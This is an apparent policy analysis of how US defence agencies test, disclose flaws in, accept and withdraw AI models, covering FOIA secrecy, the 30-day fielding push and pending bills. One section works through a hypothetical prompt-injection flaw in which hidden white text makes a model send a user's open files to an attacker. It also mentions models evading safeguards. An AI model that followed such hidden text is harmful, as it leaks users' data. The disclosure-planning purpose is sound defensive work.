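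On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records about the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, and on 1 September it sued them. It asked for the framework's text, the terms for companies, the names of participants and the criteria for choosing who gets early access to models, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It refused despite an agreement between the two sides in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

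One of the 30 records is the seven-page framework, which the government withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. The use of Exemption 1, which covers classified information, is surprising because in August a White House official had discussed the framework as unclassified, saying this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified some or all of it later. The use of Exemption 5 is also questionable, because it protects communications inside government and Protect Democracy alleges that officials shared the framework with selected AI companies.

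Courts sometimes ask agencies for better reasons for withholding records. In September 2024 a federal judge found that the DoD had not adequately explained why it was withholding, as critical infrastructure information, 5,000 pages about its use of AI, according to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The judge did not order the DoD to release the pages and denied both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial.

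The White House argues that parts of the reviews need to stay secret because the tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. This is a strong reason to withhold questions and thresholds but a weaker one for withholding procedures and participants, though some of those may still be sensitive. A published failure could badly damage a company about to go public, and the company might then refuse the next review.

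Agencies that want neither full publication nor complete secrecy have several options, including a summary report. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is a good model, since it reported that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part without requiring readers to go through 1,300 records. DOT&E's annual reports did something similar for weapons. An agency worried about exposing its weaknesses could publish much less, such as the model's name and version, the test date, who ran the test, the number of tasks, and whether officials approved, restricted or rejected the model. The public would then know that testing took place, and an enemy would learn very little.

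An agency can also share results with the vendor alone, as seems to have happened in the Astra review. The vendor learns what to fix and has less reason to fear taking part. But the vendor can then quote only the favourable findings, so the agency should require vendors to get its consent before quoting the report, and reserve the right to publish a correction.

Briefings to Congress allow officials to discuss secret results with people who can act on them. In March 2025 a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee heard from Cyber Command, DARPA and the CDAO in a closed session before opening a public hearing on AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). Senators can ask for the failure rate in a closed session but cannot repeat it in public, and they rely on the agency to mention problems they do not know about. Briefings also help only if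 they take place, and Protect Democracy says that Congress had not seen the rules of the review framework when the group sued.

Officials inside the DoD may need evaluation results as much as outsiders do. In its *Pathway to AI Readiness*, CDAO tells teams to ask themselves how they communicate these results "across the organization". Sharing them would help, since another office may be about to buy the model a team has tested.

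### A flaw that also affects civilians

Suppose a contractor's red team is testing a commercial model for the port office. The team finds that a sentence in white text at the foot of a report makes the model copy the user's other open files into a web link, which sends them to whoever wrote the sentence. The developer sells the same model to hospitals and law firms.

On the office's isolated network, the link leads nowhere, so the flaw does little damage. Civilian users are in much more danger, but the office has no direct reason to hurry on their behalf. For that reason, it should agree the order and deadlines before testing starts. One workable plan would be:

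| When | Who learns of it | What they receive | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | The agency's test lead and DoD offices that use the model | Full report | Turn off the file feature where the network is not isolated |
| Within two days | The developer's security team | Unclassified description and some working examples | Use them only to fix the flaw; confirm receipt; accept a deadline |
| Within a week | CAISI, the NSA and CISA | The same description and the remaining examples | No publication before the deadline |
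| As soon as a workaround exists | Hospitals and other exposed customers | The workaround, without the attack | The developer sends it; the agency checks that it has |
| After the fix, or after about 90 days | The public | Affected versions, the danger and the remedy | The developer and the agency publish together if they can |
| Next closed session | Congressional committees | How serious it was and how long each step took | Classified details stay in the room |

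The red team tells the developer before it tells most of the government because only the developer can fix the model for everyone. To do this quickly, the team needs a version of the example that contains no real port reports. A cleared specialist can write one about an invented shipping company in an hour or two, so nobody has to wait for the developer's engineers to obtain clearances.

The agency should keep some examples back from the developer for the retest. If the red team has 60 versions of the hidden sentence that work, it could hand over 20 and keep 40. If none of the 20 works after the fix but 26 of the other 40 do, the developer has blocked the examples it was given without fixing the flaw. If none of the 40 works either, the fix is probably sound, though the test can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to about 7% on such sentences.

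Intelligence agencies may want to delay reporting a flaw to the model's developer, because a sentence that can be used to steal a lawyer's files could also be used to steal those of a foreign official who uses the same model. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the US government published in 2017, officials from several agencies decide together whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. It is unclear whether they apply the process to the behaviour of AI models. When American hospitals use the model, the case for telling the developer is strong, because a hostile service could find the same sentence and the agency would have no way of knowing.

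The agency might also send the flaw to GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house for software weaknesses that the White House launched in July 2026. The Treasury was to set it up in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Reporting the flaw there might help the agency find out whether other companies' models have the same weakness. But the government has not published the terms for taking part, and Protect Democracy points out that outsiders cannot tell whether GOLD EAGLE accepts failures in AI models. The agency would also still need to tell the developer, because *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, advises that GOLD EAGLE does not replace traditional disclosure programmes.

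A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share such reports, but Congress has been extending it for short periods, and it lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. A contractor should therefore check that the law is in force before sending anything to other companies, or let the agency send the report.

From the start, the contracts should give the government ownership of the red team's findings, so that neither the contractor nor the developer can forbid it to pass them on. They should also require the developer to name someone who accepts reports at any hour and to promise not to sue testers who follow the rules, even if the attack breaks its terms of service. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, made a similar point about the White House scheme in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, saying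 that vulnerability disclosure in ordinary software matured once it had set channels for reports, timelines and promises not to sue testers.

A deadline of about 90 days, which is common for software flaws, keeps a developer from postponing the repair indefinitely. A filter that removes hidden text might take days, while retraining the model might take months, so the agency and the developer should be able to extend the deadline if exposed customers have a workaround. If criminals are already using the flaw, the agency should warn the public at once, even without a fix.

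The agency also has to fix its own copies of the model before anyone publishes the flaw. A commercial customer may receive the fix overnight, but a classified network that reaches outside systems through a guarded connection could run the old version for weeks. If the public notice comes out during that time, an enemy can learn from it how to attack the model the military is still using.

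## Turning test results into decisions to accept, retest or withdraw a model

An agency can pay for excellent testing and then ignore the results. If the harness shows that a new model misses one departed warship in ten, the port office can reject the model, give it to analysts with a warning, or field it regardless. A law, a contract or a security official only sometimes removes that choice. Congress's strictest testing rules cover major weapons, not chatbots. A contract can make payment depend on a score, but officials must negotiate that term, and DIU's rules let them declare a prototype successful on other grounds. The official who grants an authority to operate (ATO) looks mainly at security, so a model that is harmless to the network but often wrong about ships could still get one.

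The DoD's general guidance on AI is weaker still. In 2021 the department set out six principles for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring but are too general to tell an official how much risk is too much. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how well projects follow the principles, said they come from a memo, not a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Of the ten projects whose officials GAO surveyed, six had identified risks in using the systems in the field, as testing is meant to do, and four had requirements that did not match the principles, the officials said. Ten projects are too few to represent the total of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

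### Agreeing the rule before the scores

Before testing any model, an office can commit in writing to what it will do with each possible result. Suppose the port office requires a model to get at least 80% of its lists right and tests each candidate on 400 tasks.

| Score on 400 tasks | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 80.4% to 87.6% | Accept |
| 82% | 78.2% to 85.8% | Retest, or accept for limited use |
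| 75% | 70.8% to 79.2% | Reject |

For the result in the middle row, another 400 tasks with the same score would narrow the interval only to 79.3–84.7%, which still includes 80%. The office would need about 1,600 tasks in all to exclude 80%, and writing the extra 1,200 would take a specialist 4,800 hours at four hours each. The office would probably do better to accept the model on condition that an analyst checks every list.

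If an office keeps retesting a model until it passes, a model that falls short of the standard will often pass by chance. A model that truly gets 78% of lists right has about an 18% chance of scoring 80% or more on a fresh set of 400 tasks, and about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The rule should therefore limit the number of retests and pool all the results.

Withdrawal needs its own rule, because evidence from daily work arrives slowly. Suppose the office accepted a model that is right 84% of the time, and will withdraw it if fewer than 60 of 80 lists are correct. An unchanged model would fail this check only about 1% of the time, while one whose accuracy had fallen to 70% would fail it about 80% of the time. But at one list a day, the office would wait nearly three months for the result. Rerunning the 400 stored tasks would reveal a change in the model within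 a day or two. It would miss a change in the world, such as a new style of port report, so the office needs both checks.

### Thirty days against three to six months

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 gives officials little time to make decisions. The Department of War (2026) made fielding new models within 30 days of release "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The strategy lists authorisations to operate (ATOs) and test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. The department also asks them to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

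That claim is easier to judge for one use at a time. Suppose the new model gets 88% of the port lists right and the old one 84%. An office that produces one list a day and waits 150 extra days for approval will get about six more wrong lists. On a connected network, the wait is worth that if it lets testers find a flaw that sends analysts' files to a stranger. For a program that warns of incoming drones, which has the same 30-day target, a four-point gain might save lives every week and could justify the extra risk.

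The strategy gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made it another primary criterion, but did not give accuracy or reliability the same status. Officials are to base decisions to keep funding or retire AI tools mainly on usage and mission impact. Usage is a poor guide, because busy analysts may rely heavily on a tool that is fluent but wrong. Mission impact is a better one if the CDAO counts a tool's errors as well as the time it saves.

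The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX. He said the department now treated barriers in authorisation and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Courtney said an ATO takes three to six months in all three services, but he gave no source. The Army also needs a separate assessment for computers in the field, because approval for its office network does not carry over to them. The table compares a wait of that length with one way of meeting the 30-day target. The durations in the right-hand column are illustrative.

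| Days after public release | Security approval first, mission tests afterwards | A 30-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Little that is specific to the new model | Authorise the platform; sign a contract that covers new versions; write tasks and the pass mark; test early if the developer allows it |
| 0–5 | Change the contract; start the security review | Install the model; run security scans and the 400 automated tasks together |
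| 6–20 | Review continues | Five analysts do 200 hours of trials while a red team attacks new features |
| 21–25 | Review continues | Mark the answers and apply the rule |
| 26–30 | Review continues | Give the model to a small group; keep the old one running |
| 31–90 | Review continues | Watch for faults; extend to all users if there are none |
| 90–180 or later | Approval arrives; mission tests begin | Test in field exercises, possibly on a newer version |

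Most of the time saved comes from work done before release. If security officials approve a platform and the kinds of model that may run on it, a new version needs only a check that it stays within those limits. Courtney suggested this for GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI service. His figure of three to six months describes approval of whole systems, so it may overstate the delay for a model that replaces another on an approved platform.

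Automated tasks, red-team tests and analyst trials can also overlap, provided the office accepts that analysts may waste some time on a model that fails the security scan. The plan drops separate reviews by each service and postpones field exercises until the model is in use. It also gives up any real chance of finding rare faults before then. Testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a thousand tasks. A machine can run that many, but analysts would need 1,500 hours at half an hour per task.

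A fast schedule therefore depends on monitoring after fielding. The most worrying finding in the GAO survey is that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once deployed.

DoD still requires formal approval under the strategy so far. Under rules in force since 8 September 2026, its offices can use AI services to write proprietary software only if the services have explicit cybersecurity authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The vendor must also let designated officials audit the service's use. To speed up approval, Congress added mandatory timelines for the officials who authorise cloud-hosted services in section 1521 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense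 Authorization Act* (2026) explains. Deadlines help if the delay comes from files waiting to be reviewed, but if too few people can assess a model, officials will meet the deadlines by assessing models less thoroughly.

### What Congress requires by 2028

The same defence act contains the nearest thing to a general rule on assessing AI. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). Congress told the Secretary to set up a team, led by the head of the CDAO, with members from the armed services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the offices for information technology, research and acquisition. The team has to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, which must include:

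- performance standards, and procedures for testing against them;
- requirements for documenting how developers built a model;
- methods of assessment, and time periods for validating models;
- compliance with ethical principles and security rules;
- procedures for using assessments by agencies outside the DoD.

Congress left the team to set the standards. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found this understandable, because thresholds fixed by statute go out of date and are hard to change. They objected more to undefined phrases such as "ultimate use case-based risk", which the team must use to decide how demanding each assessment should be.

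Congress required the DoD to assess AI systems but not to withdraw those that do badly. The team must also design a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI, and could write it so that a poor assessment stops a project. This section of the statute does not require independent testers or bar developers from testing their own models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the statute, but it might treat the details of the framework as ordinary policy and waive those.

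The provision on other agencies' assessments would let a CAISI result count towards the DoD's framework. The framework would need to specify how closely the tested version and settings must match those of the model being bought, or offices will use results from a different model.

Congress required the DoD to assess only "major" AI systems. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and support military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The definition leaves out systems used solely for research or testing. The port tool, with a dozen analysts, would fall short of the user threshold even if admirals acted on its lists every morning, while a chatbot offered to every employee would easily meet it. Basumallik and colleagues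 also objected that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A test based on the harm an error could do would be better than a headcount, though harder to apply consistently.

| Deadline | What the DoD must finish | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team | No public confirmation |
| 1 January 2027 | Name organisations to lead on AI in each functional area | Not yet due |
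| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework | Not yet due |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major systems | Not yet due |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, having named a successor by 30 June | Not yet due |

Nothing public shows whether the DoD set up the team on time. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed the June deadline but did not report that the department had met it. The GenAI.mil Task Force that the department announced in May is a different body. Two captains lead it, and its job during a 180-day pilot is to place technical experts in units and help them use AI (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*).

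The lack of a public announcement proves little, because Congress asked only for a briefing within 30 days of completing each step. On a literal reading, a missed deadline does not require a briefing, so the armed services committees would have to notice it themselves.

The work may be going slowly. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and by April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that had moved their office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who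 also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The CDAO must therefore write the assessment rules and report each month on how fast it deploys AI, while answering to the official who can waive requirements.

Even if it is on schedule, the framework will arrive 508 days after Hegseth's strategy, enough time for 16 of his 30-day cycles. Developing it is hard, and Basumallik and colleagues acknowledged that Congress sometimes sets agencies unrealistically short deadlines. Until it arrives, an office choosing a model has to use its own rule.

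In June 2026 the White House set a shorter deadline. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can bring in the newest models from several vendors. Both periods ended in early October. Two White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how the review of buying procedures would fit with the guidelines that the CDAO's team is supposed to write.

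### Who sets a model's limits and who can change it

An office that accepts a model also needs to know that the model will stay available and unchanged. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Requiring the office to approve changes protects testers from unannounced updates, but it can also slow repairs. Even if the developer has a fix for the hidden-text flaw ready overnight, it has to wait for approval. The contract could allow emergency security fixes immediately, but require a rerun of the stored tasks within a day and include a right to go back to the old version.

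Limits on how a model may be used are more contentious. In his January strategy, Hegseth gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. In May, the DoD signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Under such terms, the law and the department's policies set the limits instead of the company's own usage policy, and the department can rewrite its policies.

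Anthropic was not among the eight. It had objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of US citizens and autonomous lethal weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026) reported the Pentagon's reply that its guidelines already prohibited using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide to kill a target on its own. Anthropic feared that the guidelines had loopholes. After the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation. Hegseth refused to reconsider the label when the company asked, and the dispute was still unresolved in October.

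The Pentagon has a reasonable case that an elected government and its commanders should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation during a war. But GAO's finding about the responsible AI principles shows that some of the department's promises rest on memos rather than binding instructions. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed statutory limits on surveillance, lethal force and nuclear weapons, and argued that enacting them earlier might have prevented the dispute.

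Testing can settle only some disagreements about limits on a model's use. If a developer believes that its model cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, a test harness can measure how often it fails, and the office can apply a pass mark. But no benchmark can show whether the government should use AI to watch its own citizens. A contract could separate the two kinds of limit by letting the developer submit evidence that a model is unreliable for a particular task and requiring the office to respond in writing before it goes ahead.

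The most public removal of a model from defence work so far thus followed a disagreement over contract terms rather than a test result. The June memorandum may lead to more such cases, because it tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year, including for test and evaluation. An agency could therefore keep testing a company's model after it had stopped using it, which would let officials see what they were giving up.

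### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Testing also depends on developers telling the department when something goes wrong. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to make that compulsory for the largest suppliers, and introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. The bill's number is S. 5601, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

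It would apply to companies with, or seeking, DoD contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue the regulations. Companies would then have to:

- report their security measures and any known or suspected material incidents, such as theft of model weights, as well as past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without instructions;
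- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report incidents that pose an acute national security risk within 72 hours of discovery;
- report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material.

After a 72-hour notice, the Secretary would have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

Banks is mainly concerned about espionage. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he wrote to Hegseth, warning that a malicious employee could steal model weights or plant a hidden weakness in a defence system. He cited a former Google engineer's conviction for economic espionage but identified no new case at the companies working with the military. Gillibrand focused more on the lack of "commonsense guardrails" for the models themselves.

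The bill would give test offices useful warnings. A developer that found in March that its model was evading safeguards could not wait until the next contract to tell the DoD, and the port office could rerun its tests that month. But the seven-day deadline starts to run only when the company finds that a problem is material, so a company that takes six weeks to reach that view could still report on time. The certificates would also lag behind the models, since a supplier that meets the 30-day target could deliver three versions between one certificate and the next.

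The $100 million threshold leaves out most testing firms. A small contractor that holds sealed benchmark questions would not have to report their theft under this bill, and even Striveworks' contract of up to $70 million is below the threshold. The threshold spares small companies a heavy burden, but the DoD needs to include an equivalent reporting requirement in its testing contracts.

The bill would not require the DoD to retest or withdraw a model after a bad report. Other proposals come closer to such a requirement. One from a House subcommittee would create a DoD programme for reporting AI systems that operate outside approved guardrails or lose performance, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require a fresh review when the AI in a weapon changes significantly.

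Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler went further with a bill introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA up to 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a powerful model before its first release or after substantial changes, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. Test results would therefore affect civilian as well as military access, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

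S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and no vote on it is known. Its best route to passage would be the defence act for fiscal 2027. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A month later the two chambers had still not agreed a common text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain. If Congress does not pass S. 5601 before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Jack Reed, who called the DOT&E cut reckless, is in line to lead the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bill is bipartisan and could survive the change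 of control, but it may become a lower priority.

### Two plans for faster decisions

The Federation of American Scientists memo and Courtney's paper both suggest ways to fit testing into a department in a hurry. The memo proposes moving testing ahead of the purchase, and the paper proposes shortening the approval that comes afterward.

| | Federation memo | Courtney's paper |
|---|---|---|
| When testing happens | Before the contract award, then again after deployment | At certification, with quarterly joint reviews of priority projects |
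| How strict it is | Tests suited to each use and region | Three tiers: 72 hours, 15 days, or a full case |
| Who runs it | The CDAO, with DIU and civilian AI officers | A joint board chaired by the head of the CDAO |
| What offices share | A central store of benchmarks and results | A file of evidence that travels with each model |

Under the Federation's plan, a firm selling through a marketplace such as Tradewinds would have to test its product on the DoD's benchmarks. Procurement officers would attend workshops on using the scores when they award contracts. Buyers would learn much more from the scores than from a video. Firms would have to spend time and money on the tests, and the burden would be heaviest for small firms unless the DoD ran the tests itself. A central store of results would also be a valuable target for spies, since it would hold every model's weaknesses in one place.

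The 30-day rule creates a harder problem for this plan. A score obtained before the award describes only the model on sale that month, but the contract may cover every version the firm releases for years. The award test would be useful mainly as a baseline, so the contract would have to require the same test for each new version. According to the memo, models should be benchmarked after deployment, but nobody has settled how often.

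Courtney's lowest tier covers low-risk office tools, such as chatbots and document summarisers, and involves automated scans and benchmarks within 72 hours. The middle tier covers mission support, such as intelligence analysis, and lets one service accept another's certificate after a 15-day review. Targeting and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use.

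Matching the effort to the risk makes sense, and 15 days would fit inside the 30. But the port tool supports intelligence analysis as well as summarising documents. An office short of time would be tempted to call it a summariser and finish in 72 hours, so someone outside the office should choose the tier. The 15 days apply only after another service has certified the model, and Courtney gives no time limit for that first certificate.

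He would make red-teaming a compulsory gate for every model, which would tie bad results more closely to the decision on a model than the Federation's workshops do. The evidence file would list the model's training history, the data behind it, any parts taken from other models, the results of attacks on it and the government's rights to use it. The Navy could then read what the Air Force had found. Developers that keep their training data secret would probably withhold some of this evidence too.

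Courtney expects the services to resist, and suggests returning certification to them if the board misses its deadlines in its first 18 months. He also warns that some vendors will object to wider government rights. He does not estimate the cost. Another objection is that his board and the Federation's benchmarking hub would both depend on the CDAO, which is short of specialists and has to show Hegseth that it deploys AI quickly. An official from outside the CDAO, perhaps from DOT&E, could have a vote on failed tests.

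Both plans also need a rule for when time runs out before testing is finished. Courtney proposes automatic approval for his lowest tier, which avoids delays but rewards an office for reviewing slowly. For the port tool, the safer default is to keep the old model until the new one passes. Because the two models are four points apart, this would produce about one extra wrong list for every 25 days of delay. Where waiting is more dangerous, a named official could approve the new model without a pass, in writing and with an expiry date. The June memorandum already takes this approach with companies that break its policies. An exception lasts no more than a year, and the agency head must report it to the White House within 30 days.
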